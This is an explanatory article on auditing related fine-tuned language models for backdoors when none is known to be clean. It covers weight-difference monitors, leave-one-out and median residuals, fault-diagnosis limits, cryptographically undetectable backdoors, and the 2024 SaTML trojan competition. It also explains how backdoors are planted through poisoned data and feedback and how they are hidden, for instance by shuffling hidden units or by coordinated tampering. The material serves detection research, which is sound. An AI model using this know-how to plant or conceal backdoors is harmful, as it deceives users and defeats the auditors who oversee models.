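# Auditing related fine-tuned models when none is known to be clean

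## Why auditors compare models, and what changes when none is known to be clean

Model auditing means examining a trained AI model for behaviour that its supplier did not disclose. One approach is to compare two or more models with a common origin. The auditor computes how their internal numbers differ and searches the differences for signs of tampering. Tampering here means a deliberate, undisclosed change to a model's weights or training that alters its behaviour. The comparison is easiest with a trusted reference, a version of the model that the auditor has good reason to believe is untampered. Often no such version exists, and the auditor has only a group of related models, any of which could be the altered one.

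### Fine-tuning and backdoors

Most organisations that want a specialised language model fine-tune an existing one, which means they continue its training on a smaller, narrower set of examples. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with "The answer is Lima", even when the user suggests Quito.

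The base model is the model that fine-tuning started from. It may itself have been fine-tuned earlier. If a company adapts the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, for example, the chat version is the base. Models fine-tuned from the same base are siblings. These families can be large. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B on the sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2025.

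Full fine-tuning can change every number in a model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) trains fewer numbers by leaving each original matrix unchanged and adding to it the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter consists of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, with 65,536 trainable numbers in total. Their product is also 4,096 × 4,096, but it can act in at most eight independent directions.

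A backdoor is tampering that stays hidden until a particular input appears. To plant one, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changed the target answers so that the model agreed with whatever the user had suggested. Afterwards the model answered Quito when a user wrote the phrase and suggested Quito, but still answered Lima to everyone else. The phrase is the trigger and the misplaced agreement is the payload. For a working backdoor of this kind, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted) is near 1.00, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 0.88, so ordinary testing is of little help. The phrase is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (words or fragments of words), so a tester guessing blindly would face roughly six quintillion candidates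 of that length. Triggers need not be odd strings. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built backdoors whose triggers range from a rare string to the topic of the prompt, with payloads such as a fixed reply or a negative view of one person.

### Why siblings line up

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in matrices throughout the model's layers and stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text. A layer takes a list of numbers *a*, multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*, and passes *Wa* to the next step. Token embeddings are also weights. They form a table with one row per token, and each row is the list of numbers that represents that token when processing begins.

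Subtracting one model's weights from another's is meaningful only if the weight at a given position, such as row 12 and column 40, has the same function in both. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the hidden units of a layer (its intermediate values) have no natural order, as Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues explain in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). In a layer with two hidden units, for example, swapping both the two rows of weights that feed them and the two columns that carry their results onward changes where the numbers are stored but not what the model computes. Two models trained from separate random starting points end up with unrelated arrangements, so subtracting one from the other gives noise even if they behave alike.

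Fine-tuning usually preserves the order of the base model's units, so unit 12 in one sibling still corresponds to unit 12 in another. Zhu and colleagues used this to test whether two models are related, by matching each row of one model to the most similar row of the other and checking whether the matching reproduces the original order. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. The correspondence held even for Llemma, which was trained on a further 750 billion tokens starting from Llama 2.

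Auditors can also compare siblings' embeddings and activations directly. Siblings normally share a vocabulary, so row 5,000 of the embedding table belongs to the same token in each, and the activations that one text produces in two siblings can be compared number by number. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison of activations to work out what a model's fine-tuning was about. A model from another family may split text into different tokens, and auditors need some way to match the two models before comparing them.

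### An audit with a trusted reference

*Watch the Weights* is a good example of what an auditor can do with a base model that is available and believed clean. The method starts from the weight difference, the result of subtracting one model's weights from another's, entry by entry:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

For any activation *a*, the outputs of the two versions of the matrix differ by exactly ΔW·*a*, so ΔW records every change fine-tuning made to this matrix. But ΔW is a grid of millions of numbers, and Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that such differences are not generally interpretable on their own.

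Singular value decomposition, or SVD, breaks the grid into simple pieces ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has one input direction *v*, one output direction *u* and a strength σ. It measures how much of the incoming activation lies along *v*, multiplies that amount by σ, and adds the result to the output along *u*. The pieces with the largest σ are the largest changes.

Zhong and Raghunathan use an idealised case to explain why a large piece should correspond to a new behaviour. Suppose gradient descent, the usual training procedure, trains a matrix on a single fixed input *v*. Each step adds some column of numbers multiplied by vᵀ to the matrix. However many steps there are, their sum is also one column multiplied by vᵀ, which is a single piece of the decomposition. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs and changes many matrices at once, so this case only gives an intuition,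 and the support for the method has to come from experiments.

In practice they decompose two matrices per layer, the ones whose output goes directly into the model's running activations, and keep the 20 largest output directions of each. They then run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the range of cosine similarities for each direction. Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely an activation points along the direction. They flag any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range. If *n* − 1 harmless inputs have set the range for a direction, one more harmless input has a 1/*n* chance of being the lowest of the *n* and a 1/*n* chance of being the highest. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*, which shrinks as traffic accumulates.

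The experiments tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, all built on versions of Llama 2 7B. Triggers such as "BadMagic" and "SpyL4bb" made the models comply with harmful requests. In eight of the nine, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the time the model had finished its answer. False positives stayed below 1% throughout. The monitor flagged only 66.67% for the ninth model, which had three alternative triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in ordinary chat. That probably explains only part of the gap, since the monitor still flagged only 69.70% after the model was retrained with three rare strings.

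To interpret a direction, the auditor collects the conversations that push activations furthest along it and looks for what they have in common. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations, using a language model to summarise the most extreme ones. They linked 26 directions in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to emoji, compared with one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen then used emoji in half of 50 replies where they would have been suitable, and the other two models did so in 26% and 6%. The method misses a backdoor if its trigger never appears in the conversations, because none of them will push activations far along the backdoor's direction.

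The subtraction also relies on the hidden units being in the same order in both models. An attacker can shuffle them after fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this hides a backdoor from weight comparisons, though not from comparisons of activations or outputs. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the shuffling would be easy to notice, because it makes the weight difference from the base model implausibly large.

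To see how much the base model contributes, Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the analysis on five models whose backdoors came from poisoned human feedback, decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly without subtracting the base weights.

| Model | Triggered prompts flagged, base subtracted (false positives under 1%) | Triggered prompts flagged, nothing subtracted (false positives about 10%) |
|---|---|---|
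| trojan1 | 98.72% | 6.71% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 41.21% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 6.39% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% |

For trojan1 and trojan4, the version without the base did worse than flagging prompts at random. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that leftovers of the model's random initialisation obscure the fine-tuning. An auditor without the base could not tell in advance which of the five cases applied.

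Even with a clean base, an auditor still needs to know what a normal fine-tune looks like. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it. The rankings for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of one base had a correlation of +0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up was common to any fine-tune of that base. Khilar therefore scored each token against a handful of clean siblings. This audit needs both a trusted base to subtract and trusted siblings to set the scale for the scores.

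### Three ways to be without a reference

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. It concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and that it degrades significantly on large ones. An auditor can lack a reference set for quite different reasons.

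The base model may be withheld or unidentified. Sharing platforms let uploaders name the model they started from, but Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, note that this entry is optional and self-reported, with no mechanism to verify it. The coding company Cursor released a model without disclosing that it was built on the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5. This became known only after Kimi employees looked into it, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A backdoor-hunting puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street also left solvers to identify the base themselves, according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. Comparing siblings partly solves this problem. If two siblings have weights B + Δ₁ and B + Δ₂, their difference is Δ₁ − Δ₂, so the auditor doesn't need to see B. However,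 the result mixes two fine-tunes, neither of which is known to be clean.

In other cases the auditor has the base but does not trust it. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume in their comparisons that someone inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning a benign base. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet third-party models and datasets fully, and Ogawa and colleagues stress that a parent model's vulnerabilities pass to its children. A backdoor in the base would be a shared component, a change present in every sibling. It would cancel whether the auditor subtracted the base from a sibling or one sibling from another.

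Outsourced training is a different case because the client may know and trust the base model. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) consider a client who sends the same training job, with the same starting weights, to several cloud providers and trusts none of them individually. The client can subtract the starting weights from the returned weights, but the difference contains the training the client ordered as well as any backdoor, and there is no clean finished model to compare it with. In place of a trusted model, Jia and colleagues rely on the assumptions that some of the providers are honest, that the providers do not collude, and that the malicious ones do not use identical backdoors.

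### Three separate questions

An auditor with a group of siblings may want to know whether any of them has been tampered with, which one, or where in that model the change lies. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If every sibling inherited a backdoor from the base, the whole group is compromised but no model stands out. With only two siblings, a suspicious difference between their weights may be good evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whose fine-tuning was responsible, because subtracting in the opposite order only reverses the signs. A third sibling can help identify which of the two was changed, provided it does not carry the same change.

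Auditors' needs also vary. A client choosing among cloud providers mainly needs to know which one to drop. Someone trying to repair a model needs to know where the backdoor is, and here a trace in the weights can mislead. Khilar's method correctly identified a token of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by examining early layers, yet restoring every weight it had examined to its base value left the attack success rate at 0.97. In a 32-layer model, no window of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were.

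## What differences between models can and cannot establish

An auditor who compares sibling models sees only how they differ from one another. Some kinds of tampering leave no trace in those differences, however many models the auditor compares. Other kinds do leave a trace, but the auditor must make assumptions about where the models came from to treat it as evidence.

### An additive model of the siblings

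The weights of sibling number *i* are the sum of four parts:

W_i = B + C + T_i + e_i

B is the base model as it would be without tampering. C is the shared component, whether the siblings inherited it from a tampered base or each acquired it during fine-tuning. T_i is the tampering specific to model *i*, and is zero if there was none. e_i is the remaining benign variation from the model's own data, settings and chance. The formula only labels parts of the weights, since any set of weights can be split this way. It does not imply that behaviours add up in the same way, because changes to different weights can interact.

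Subtracting one sibling from another gives

W_i − W_j = (T_i − T_j) + (e_i − e_j)

B cancels, but so does C. No weighted sum of the siblings can remove B and keep C. If the auditor multiplies the models by weights c₁, c₂, …, c_n and adds them up, the result contains B and C each multiplied by c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n, so both cancel if that total is zero and both remain otherwise. Statisticians call a weighted sum whose weights add up to zero a contrast. Subtracting the average of all the other models from one model is a contrast, so it also removes C.

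Comparing every pair of *n* models gives only *n* − 1 independent contrasts. Ten siblings form 45 pairs, but once the auditor has subtracted model 1 from each of the other nine, the remaining differences follow by arithmetic. For example, W₂ − W₃ = (W₂ − W₁) − (W₃ − W₁). The contrasts omit the overall level of the weights, which contains C mixed with B.

Take a single weight in three siblings, and leave out benign variation to keep the numbers simple:

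| | B | C | T₁, T₂, T₃ | Weights | Models 2 and 3 minus model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model has a shared component | 5 | 0 | 0, 0, 2 | 5, 5, 7 | 0, 2 |
| Every model has a shared component | 5 | 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 8, 8, 10 | 0, 2 |

The differences between the models are the same in both cases. An auditor who knows that B is 5 can tell the cases apart. Without knowing B, even looking at the weights themselves isn't enough, because 8, 8 and 10 would also result from a base of 8 with no shared component. Adding more sibling models, even a thousand, would help average out the benign variation but wouldn't solve this problem, because each of them contains the same C.

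The differences in the example also don't establish which models were altered. The weights 5, 5 and 7 could result from a base of 5 if someone raised the weight by 2 in model 3, or from a base of 7 if someone lowered it by 2 in models 1 and 2. In the second case, model 3 would be the only clean model, even though it looks like the altered one.

These limits apply to comparison, not to auditing in general. If every sibling has the same backdoor, an auditor who happens to send the trigger to any of them will see the payload and may well recognise it as wrong. Comparing the siblings' replies would not reveal the backdoor, because the replies would all be wrong in the same way.

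### What the auditor has to assume

An auditor can treat a difference between models as evidence of tampering only by assuming that the models have a common origin, their benign variation is comparable, enough of them are clean, the alterations are distinct, and the attackers did not coordinate.

B cancels because the models share an origin. This premise is the easiest to check from the weights, for instance with Zhu and colleagues' matching test.

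If benign differences between the models are similar in size, the auditor can use them to judge whether a particular gap is unusual. A gap of 2 would stand out if clean siblings usually differ by 0.1, but not if they usually differ by 5. This assumption of similar size fails if, say, one supplier trained on a hundred times as much data as the others, since its model could then look the most heavily altered even if it were clean.

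If enough of the models are clean, an auditor can tell from a difference between them which ones are not. In the example with weights 5, 5 and 7, the auditor can blame model 3 only by assuming that at least two of the three models are clean.

If tampered models differ from one another as well as from the clean ones, two models that agree are probably both clean. But if two attackers may have planted the same backdoor, two models that agree could just as well both have it.

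The premise that attackers do not coordinate is needed because requiring only that their alterations be distinct is too weak. Real weights never agree exactly, so even nearly identical alterations count as distinct. Suppose two attackers agree to raise a weight by about 2 but vary the details, so that three sibling models have weights of 5, 7 and 7.1. The two alterations are distinct, but the clean model, with a weight of 5, is the outlier. Ruling out coordination makes such near-agreement less likely but not impossible, since two suppliers could produce it by unknowingly using the same poisoned dataset.

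An auditor cannot confirm the last three premises, which Jia and colleagues also rely on, from the differences alone, because the same differences can arise when the premises are false. To support them, the auditor has to know who trained the models, what data the trainers used, and what they had to gain.

### Mutual diagnosis and the need for a majority

In the 1960s, engineers of fault-tolerant computers asked how many clean units are enough. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied systems whose units test one another because no separate tester is certain to work. Each test gives a pass or a fail. A working unit always gives the correct result, while a faulty unit may give either. The engineer knows that at most *t* of the *n* units are faulty and wants to identify every faulty unit from one full set of test results.

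Preparata and colleagues proved that this is possible in general only if *n* is at least 2*t* + 1, so the working units must be in the majority. To see why, suppose there are only 2*t* units, divided into two halves, P and Q. If all of P is faulty and all of Q works, the units in Q pass one another and fail every unit in P. The units in P can return anything, so they may pass one another and fail every unit in Q. The same results can occur if P works and Q is faulty. Both cases stay within the limit of *t* faults, so the engineer cannot tell which half is faulty.

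With 2*t* + 1 units and a test in each direction between every pair, the engineer can always identify the faulty units. A working unit passes only other working units, so in a closed loop where each unit passes the next, either all the units work or all are faulty. At most *t* units are faulty, so every unit in a loop of *t* + 1 must work. The results always contain such a loop, because at least *t* + 1 units work and they all pass one another. The engineer can find the loop and use its members' tests of the remaining units to identify every fault.

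A majority of working units is not enough if there are too few tests. Preparata and colleagues show that at least *t* other units must test each unit. In their example, five units form a ring and each tests only the next. If unit 1 is faulty and fails unit 2, the engineer may be unable to tell whether unit 2 is also faulty, because a faulty unit 2 could still happen to give the correct result for unit 3. An engineer can use fewer tests by finding one faulty unit, replacing it and testing again, but most of the units must still be working at the outset. Someone auditing models can usually run enough tests, since comparing every pair of siblings is easy.

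The theory also has a counterpart to the shared component. If every unit in a ring passes the next one, either none is faulty or all are. Engineers rule out the second possibility by assuming a limit on the number of faults, but the test results cannot confirm that assumption.

### When tampered models can agree

Sibling models don't test one another. The auditor compares them, which is closer to a later branch of the theory that Duarte, Ziwich and Albini (2011), in *A Survey of Comparison-Based System-Level Diagnosis*, trace back to a 1980 model by Malek. In that model, a trusted observer gives two units the same task and checks whether their outputs match. Chwa and Hakimi proposed an alternative in *Schemes for fault-tolerant computing* (1981). The two models differ only in what happens when both units are faulty:

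| Units compared | Malek's model | Chwa and Hakimi's model |
|---|---|---|
| Both working | Match | Match |
| One working, one faulty | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Both faulty | Mismatch | Match or mismatch |
| Most faults the observer can locate among ten units | 8 | 4 |

This assumption greatly affects how many faults the observer can locate. In Malek's model, only two working units can match, so a match proves that both units work, and the observer can check every other unit by comparing it with either of them. The observer can therefore locate up to *n* − 2 faults. With *n* − 1 faults, the one working unit would match nothing and look just like the faulty ones. In Chwa and Hakimi's model, a group of faulty units can all produce the same wrong output and look like a group of working units. The argument with two equal halves then applies again, so the number of faults has to be below *n*/2.

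The number of clean models an auditor needs depends on how similar the tampered ones could be. In a set of ten models, two clean ones could be enough in principle if every alteration is different, but the auditor needs six if the tampered models could all have the same alteration.

Duarte and colleagues describe an intermediate model, published by Fuhrman and Nussbaumer in 1996, with separate limits on how many units can be faulty (*f*₁) and how many faulty units can produce the same wrong output (*f*₂). Any matching group with more than *f*₂ members must be working, and at least *n* − *f*₁ units work, so an observer who compares every pair succeeds if *n* − *f*₁ is greater than *f*₂. Suppose an auditor has ten siblings and good reason to think that no single alteration occurs in more than three of them. Any four that match are then clean, and the auditor can cope with up to six tampered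 models. Setting *f*₂ to 1 gives Malek's limit, and setting it equal to *f*₁ gives Chwa and Hakimi's.

These results carry over only partly to neural networks. In the theory, working units return identical outputs, but clean sibling models have different weights and often give different replies. The auditor therefore has to decide how close two models must be to count as a match, which allows two errors that can't occur in the theory. If the threshold is too strict, clean models fail to match one another, and if it is too loose, a tampered model can match a clean one.

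The assumption that few units are faulty is also easier to defend for hardware than for models. According to an earlier survey that Duarte and colleagues cite, if units rarely become faulty, two are unlikely to be faulty at the same time. This makes sense for parts that wear out at random, but an attacker who has worked out how to tamper with one model may find the next few easy.

### When clean models are a minority

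If most of the models may be tampered with and the tampered ones may agree, the auditor cannot count on reaching a single answer, but may still be able to produce a short list of possible answers. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies how to estimate a property of genuine data, such as its mean, when only a fraction α of the data points are genuine. The rest can be anything, including points that an adversary chose after seeing the genuine ones.

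When α is one half, the adversary can submit fake data that looks just like the genuine data but has a different centre. Nobody can tell which cluster is genuine, for the same reason that nobody can choose between the two halves of the computer, but the analyst can report both centres and be confident that one is about right. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a stated error.

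For estimating a mean, they prove that a list of roughly 1/α candidates is enough. The intuition is that a candidate is worth listing only if about a fraction α of the points support it, and there is room for only about 1/α separate groups of that size. Fake points near the genuine ones can't move the estimate far, and fake points further away end up in groups of their own. The error is at most on the order of

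σ √(log(2/α) / α)

where σ is a bound on how widely the genuine points spread in any one direction. The guarantee therefore weakens as the genuine fraction shrinks.

If five of twenty siblings were clean, α would be 1/4 and the list would have about four candidates for what a clean model looks like on average. Choosing among them requires information from outside the group. Charikar and colleagues expect that on the order of log *m* verified data points will normally be enough to choose among *m* candidates. In an audit, a verified point would be a model the auditor knows is clean. So even one or two such models could be very useful, though far too few to estimate the average on their own.

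The main obstacle to using this result on weights is the amount of data it requires. The guarantee for means needs at least *d*/α points, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For the 16.8 million entries of a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with α at 1/4, the auditor would need about 67 million siblings, and even Llama 2 7B has far fewer. The auditor could instead reduce each model to, say, ten summary measurements, which would lower the requirement to 40 models but miss any tampering that didn't affect those ten. A longer list of candidates wouldn't help with the shared component either, because C is in every sibling and would therefore be in every candidate.

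### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All the limits so far come from not knowing what a clean model looks like. Another limit, from cryptography, applies even if the auditor knows exactly how the supplier was supposed to train the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. How widely this result applies depends on whether the auditor can see the weights.

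The proof covers any classifier when the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. This remains true for an auditor who can read the weights, although that auditor might notice the signature checker, which the construction does not hide.

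The result is much narrower for an auditor with full access to the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for networks with one hidden layer of cosine or ReLU units, where the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Distinguishing this distribution from ordinary randomness would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. In the cosine version, adding the secret key to an input flips the network's classification. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the construction as a proof of concept.

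Comparing models would not defeat this backdoor. The proof already allows for an auditor who trains any number of clean networks by the honest procedure. Models fine-tuned from a backdoored base would normally all inherit its random first layer, so the backdoor would be part of the shared component.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to deep networks whose first layer is again random and unchanged by training, and whose later layers can stretch or shrink differences only by limited amounts. The backdoor lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. When the first layer compresses its input strongly enough, even an auditor with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of telling the backdoored weights from honest ones. The paper also mentions a 2024 extension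 to some language models, but it requires even the honest models to contain deliberately obfuscated circuits. None of these proofs applies to an ordinary language model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

An attacker who only poisons the training data is less able to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who teach a model which inputs are triggers purely through the labels on training examples. If that training succeeds, it is a method for learning the trigger rule from examples. A defender who has full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and recover the rule. So the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

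Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger rule that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. However, the proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor starting with only a set of sibling models lacks.

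## Comparing each model with all the others

Pairwise differences between siblings quickly become too numerous to interpret one by one. The auditor can instead subtract from each model the average of all the others, which leaves one result per model to examine, called the leave-one-out residual. The auditor can use simple algebra to predict what this residual will contain when one, several or all of the models carry a change.

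### The leave-one-out residual

With *n* models, the residual of model *i* is

R_i = W_i − (sum of the other models' weights) / (n − 1)

Let M be the average of all *n* models, including model *i*. The weights of all the models then add up to nM, and those of the others add up to nM − W_i. Substituting this gives

R_i = W_i − (nM − W_i) / (n − 1) = n/(n − 1) × (W_i − M)

The residual is the model's deviation from the average of all n models, multiplied by n/(n − 1). This factor is 1.5 for three models and 1.11 for ten, and it is the same for every model and every weight. If a weight is 5, 5 and 7 in three models, the deviations from the average are −0.67, −0.67 and 1.33, and the residuals are −1, −1 and 2.

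Leaving a model out of the average therefore gives the auditor no new information. The models rank in the same order by size of residual as by size of deviation. A singular value decomposition finds the same directions in both, with every singular value multiplied by the same factor. The only gain is a more convenient scale. If only one model has changed, by T, its residual is exactly T, while its deviation from the overall average is slightly smaller because that average includes the changed model.

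### Masking and swamping

Now suppose that *k* of the *n* models contain the same change T, and ignore benign variation. When the auditor examines a tampered model, *k* − 1 of the other *n* − 1 models also contain T, so the subtraction removes part of it:

T − (k − 1)/(n − 1) × T = (n − k)/(n − 1) × T

When the auditor examines a clean model, *k* of the others contain T. The subtraction then gives the clean model a negative copy of the change, −k/(n − 1) × T. The table shows both results for ten models, as multiples of T, and the results of subtracting the median instead.

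| Models containing T | Tampered model, average subtracted | Clean model, average subtracted | Tampered model, median subtracted | Clean model, median subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.78 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.33 | −0.78 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | no clean models | 0 | no clean models |

If only one of the ten models is tampered with, it is easy to find because its residual is nine times the size of any other. With three tampered models, the ratio falls to 7:3, and with five, every residual is the same size. With seven, the three clean models have the largest residuals, so an auditor who picks out the three most unusual models will pick the clean ones. When all ten contain T, it is a shared component and disappears from the residuals.

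Statisticians call it masking when the tampered models hide one another and their residuals shrink, and swamping when the clean models' residuals grow and make those models look abnormal.

Swamping can also mislead an auditor who decomposes the residuals. Suppose T has only one component in its singular value decomposition. If three of ten models contain T, a clean model's residual contains the same input and output directions at a third of T's strength, but with a minus sign. Singular values are never negative, so the minus sign ends up in one of the direction vectors, where it is easy to overlook. The auditor could then identify the tampering correctly but blame a clean model for it.

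An auditor can fix this by measuring all ten residuals along the suspicious directions and keeping the signs. Three models would then score +0.78 and seven would score −0.33, which clearly separates two groups. The auditor must still assume that most of the models are clean to decide which group was tampered with, because seven tampered models would give the same numbers with the signs reversed.

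Masking also distorts an auditor's estimate of how much models normally vary. Suppose one of ten siblings differs from the rest by an amount T, much larger than the benign variation. If the auditor computes the standard deviation from all ten, T inflates it to about T/√10. The altered model then lies only 2.85 standard deviations from the average, however large T is, so a rule that flags anything beyond three would always miss it. Leaving the model out does help here, because the standard deviation of the other nine reflects only benign variation. But if a second model has the same change, it is among the nine when the auditor examines the first, and each of the two lies only about 2.67 standard deviations from the average of the others.

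### Why the median holds up better

An auditor can take the median of each weight across the siblings and subtract it from that weight in each model. The median is the middle value in sorted order, or the midpoint of the two middle values if the number of values is even. In the table, subtracting the median removes both masking and swamping as long as fewer than half of the models contain T.

The protection doesn't depend on how large the changes are. If one weight has the values 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 100 and 100 in five sibling models, the average is 43.06, far from every model's value, while the median is 5.2. If the attacker raised the two altered values to a million, the median would still be 5.2. To push the median above every clean value, the attacker would have to alter that weight in at least half of the models.

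An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of the values that an attacker must control to move the estimate as far as they like. For the average, one value is enough, so the breakdown point approaches zero as the number of models grows. For the median, it is one half, the same limit as in the theory of mutual diagnosis. An attacker who controls less than half of the values can still shift the median within the range of the clean values. This happens in the example, where the median of the three clean weights alone is 5.1.

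This limit applies to each weight separately, so the median can sometimes work even when every model has been tampered with. If each of ten models had a different row of its embedding table altered, at least nine of the ten values for any weight in the table would be clean. But a low-rank change to a weight matrix usually alters nearly every entry. If all ten models had such changes in the same matrix, almost every value would be altered and the guarantee would no longer apply.

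Using the median can also make the result harder to decompose. The average of ten rank-8 adapters can act in at most 80 independent directions, so subtracting it leaves a difference with a fairly simple structure. An entry-by-entry median takes values from different models at different positions, so the resulting matrix can act in far more independent directions than any of the adapters.

### When every model has its own change

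Suppose instead that each model contains a different change. The residual of model *i* is then

R_i = T_i − (sum of the other models' changes) / (n − 1)

If the changes are equally large and unrelated, no model stands out. Each change is a very long list of numbers, and unrelated lists of this kind are usually close to perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. If every change has length *t*, the squared length of each residual is

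t² + (n − 1) × (t/(n − 1))² = t² × n/(n − 1)

With five models, every residual is about 1.12*t* long, so an auditor who ranks the models by this length learns nothing about which were altered. Five clean models with equally large benign differences would look the same.

The contents of the residuals are much more informative than their lengths. Each residual contains the model's own change at full weight and each of the others' at only −1/(n − 1), which is a quarter of full weight for five models and a ninth for ten. If each change is a single piece of a decomposition and the directions don't overlap, the strongest piece of each residual is the model's own change. The auditor can therefore locate each alteration even though no model is an outlier. This fails if another model's change is more than *n* − 1 times as large, because that change would then be the strongest piece. Benign changes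 appear in the residuals in the same way, so the strongest piece shows what is distinctive about a model, which may be something harmless, such as skill at writing poetry.

This advantage disappears with only two models. The weight −1/(n − 1) becomes −1, so both changes appear at full strength in both residuals, which differ only in sign. Using the median doesn't help, because the median of two numbers is their average. With three models, each model's own change has twice the weight of either of the others in its residual, so if only one model was altered, its residual is twice as large as theirs.

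### A 2024 competition with no clean model

The main experiment on models that each have their own change was a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, described in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The organisers fine-tuned five copies of Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests and planted a different trigger in each, so none was clean. Zhong and Raghunathan later used these models, named trojan1 to trojan5, to test the effect of subtracting the base weights.

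The fine-tuning used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose the better of two replies and training moves the model towards the kind of reply they prefer. The attacker in this scenario is a dishonest annotator who adds a secret string to harmful questions and marks the harmful reply as better. Poisoned examples made up 25% of the training data. The finished models refused harmful requests unless the string appeared at the end.

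For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the replies as harmful as possible when added to any question. The organisers supplied a separate reward model that scores how safe a reply is. They ranked teams by the sum of the five models' average scores on a private set of test questions, where a lower total meant more harmful replies. The total was 12.0 with no string added and −37.7 with the inserted triggers. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,001 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of the minimum length, five tokens.

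### Finding the tokens that moved

Twelve teams made valid submissions, and the best two both started by comparing the five models' embedding tables. Training moves a token's row mainly when the token occurs in the training text. A trigger's tokens occurred unusually often in one model's data, so their rows should have moved unusually far in that model. The rows for ordinary words moved too, but all five models learned from the same underlying dataset, so much of that movement should have been shared and cancelled in the comparison. Subtracting the public base model from each model would not have removed this shared movement.

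The winning team, TML, took each pair of models *r* and *s* and computed the distance between their rows for every token:

distance = ‖v_r − v_s‖

Here v_r and v_s are the token's rows in the two models, each with 4,096 numbers, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. TML sorted the tokens by distance and kept the top 1,000 for each pair.

The list for one pair cannot show which of the two models moved a token. For example, the list for models 3 and 5 should contain tokens from both models' triggers. TML therefore kept a token as a candidate for model 3 only if it appeared in all four lists involving model 3. A token from model 5's trigger should be in the list for models 3 and 5, but there is no particular reason for it to be in the list for models 3 and 1, so this filter removes it.

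This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for each of models 2 to 5. Sixty-two candidates make about 916 million possible five-token strings, few enough for a guided search. TML started from random candidates, replaced one token at a time, and kept each replacement that lowered the reward model's score.

For model 1, the intersection still contained 480 tokens, probably because its embeddings had moved further overall than those of the other models. Its own movements would then have dominated all four of its lists, making them largely the same.

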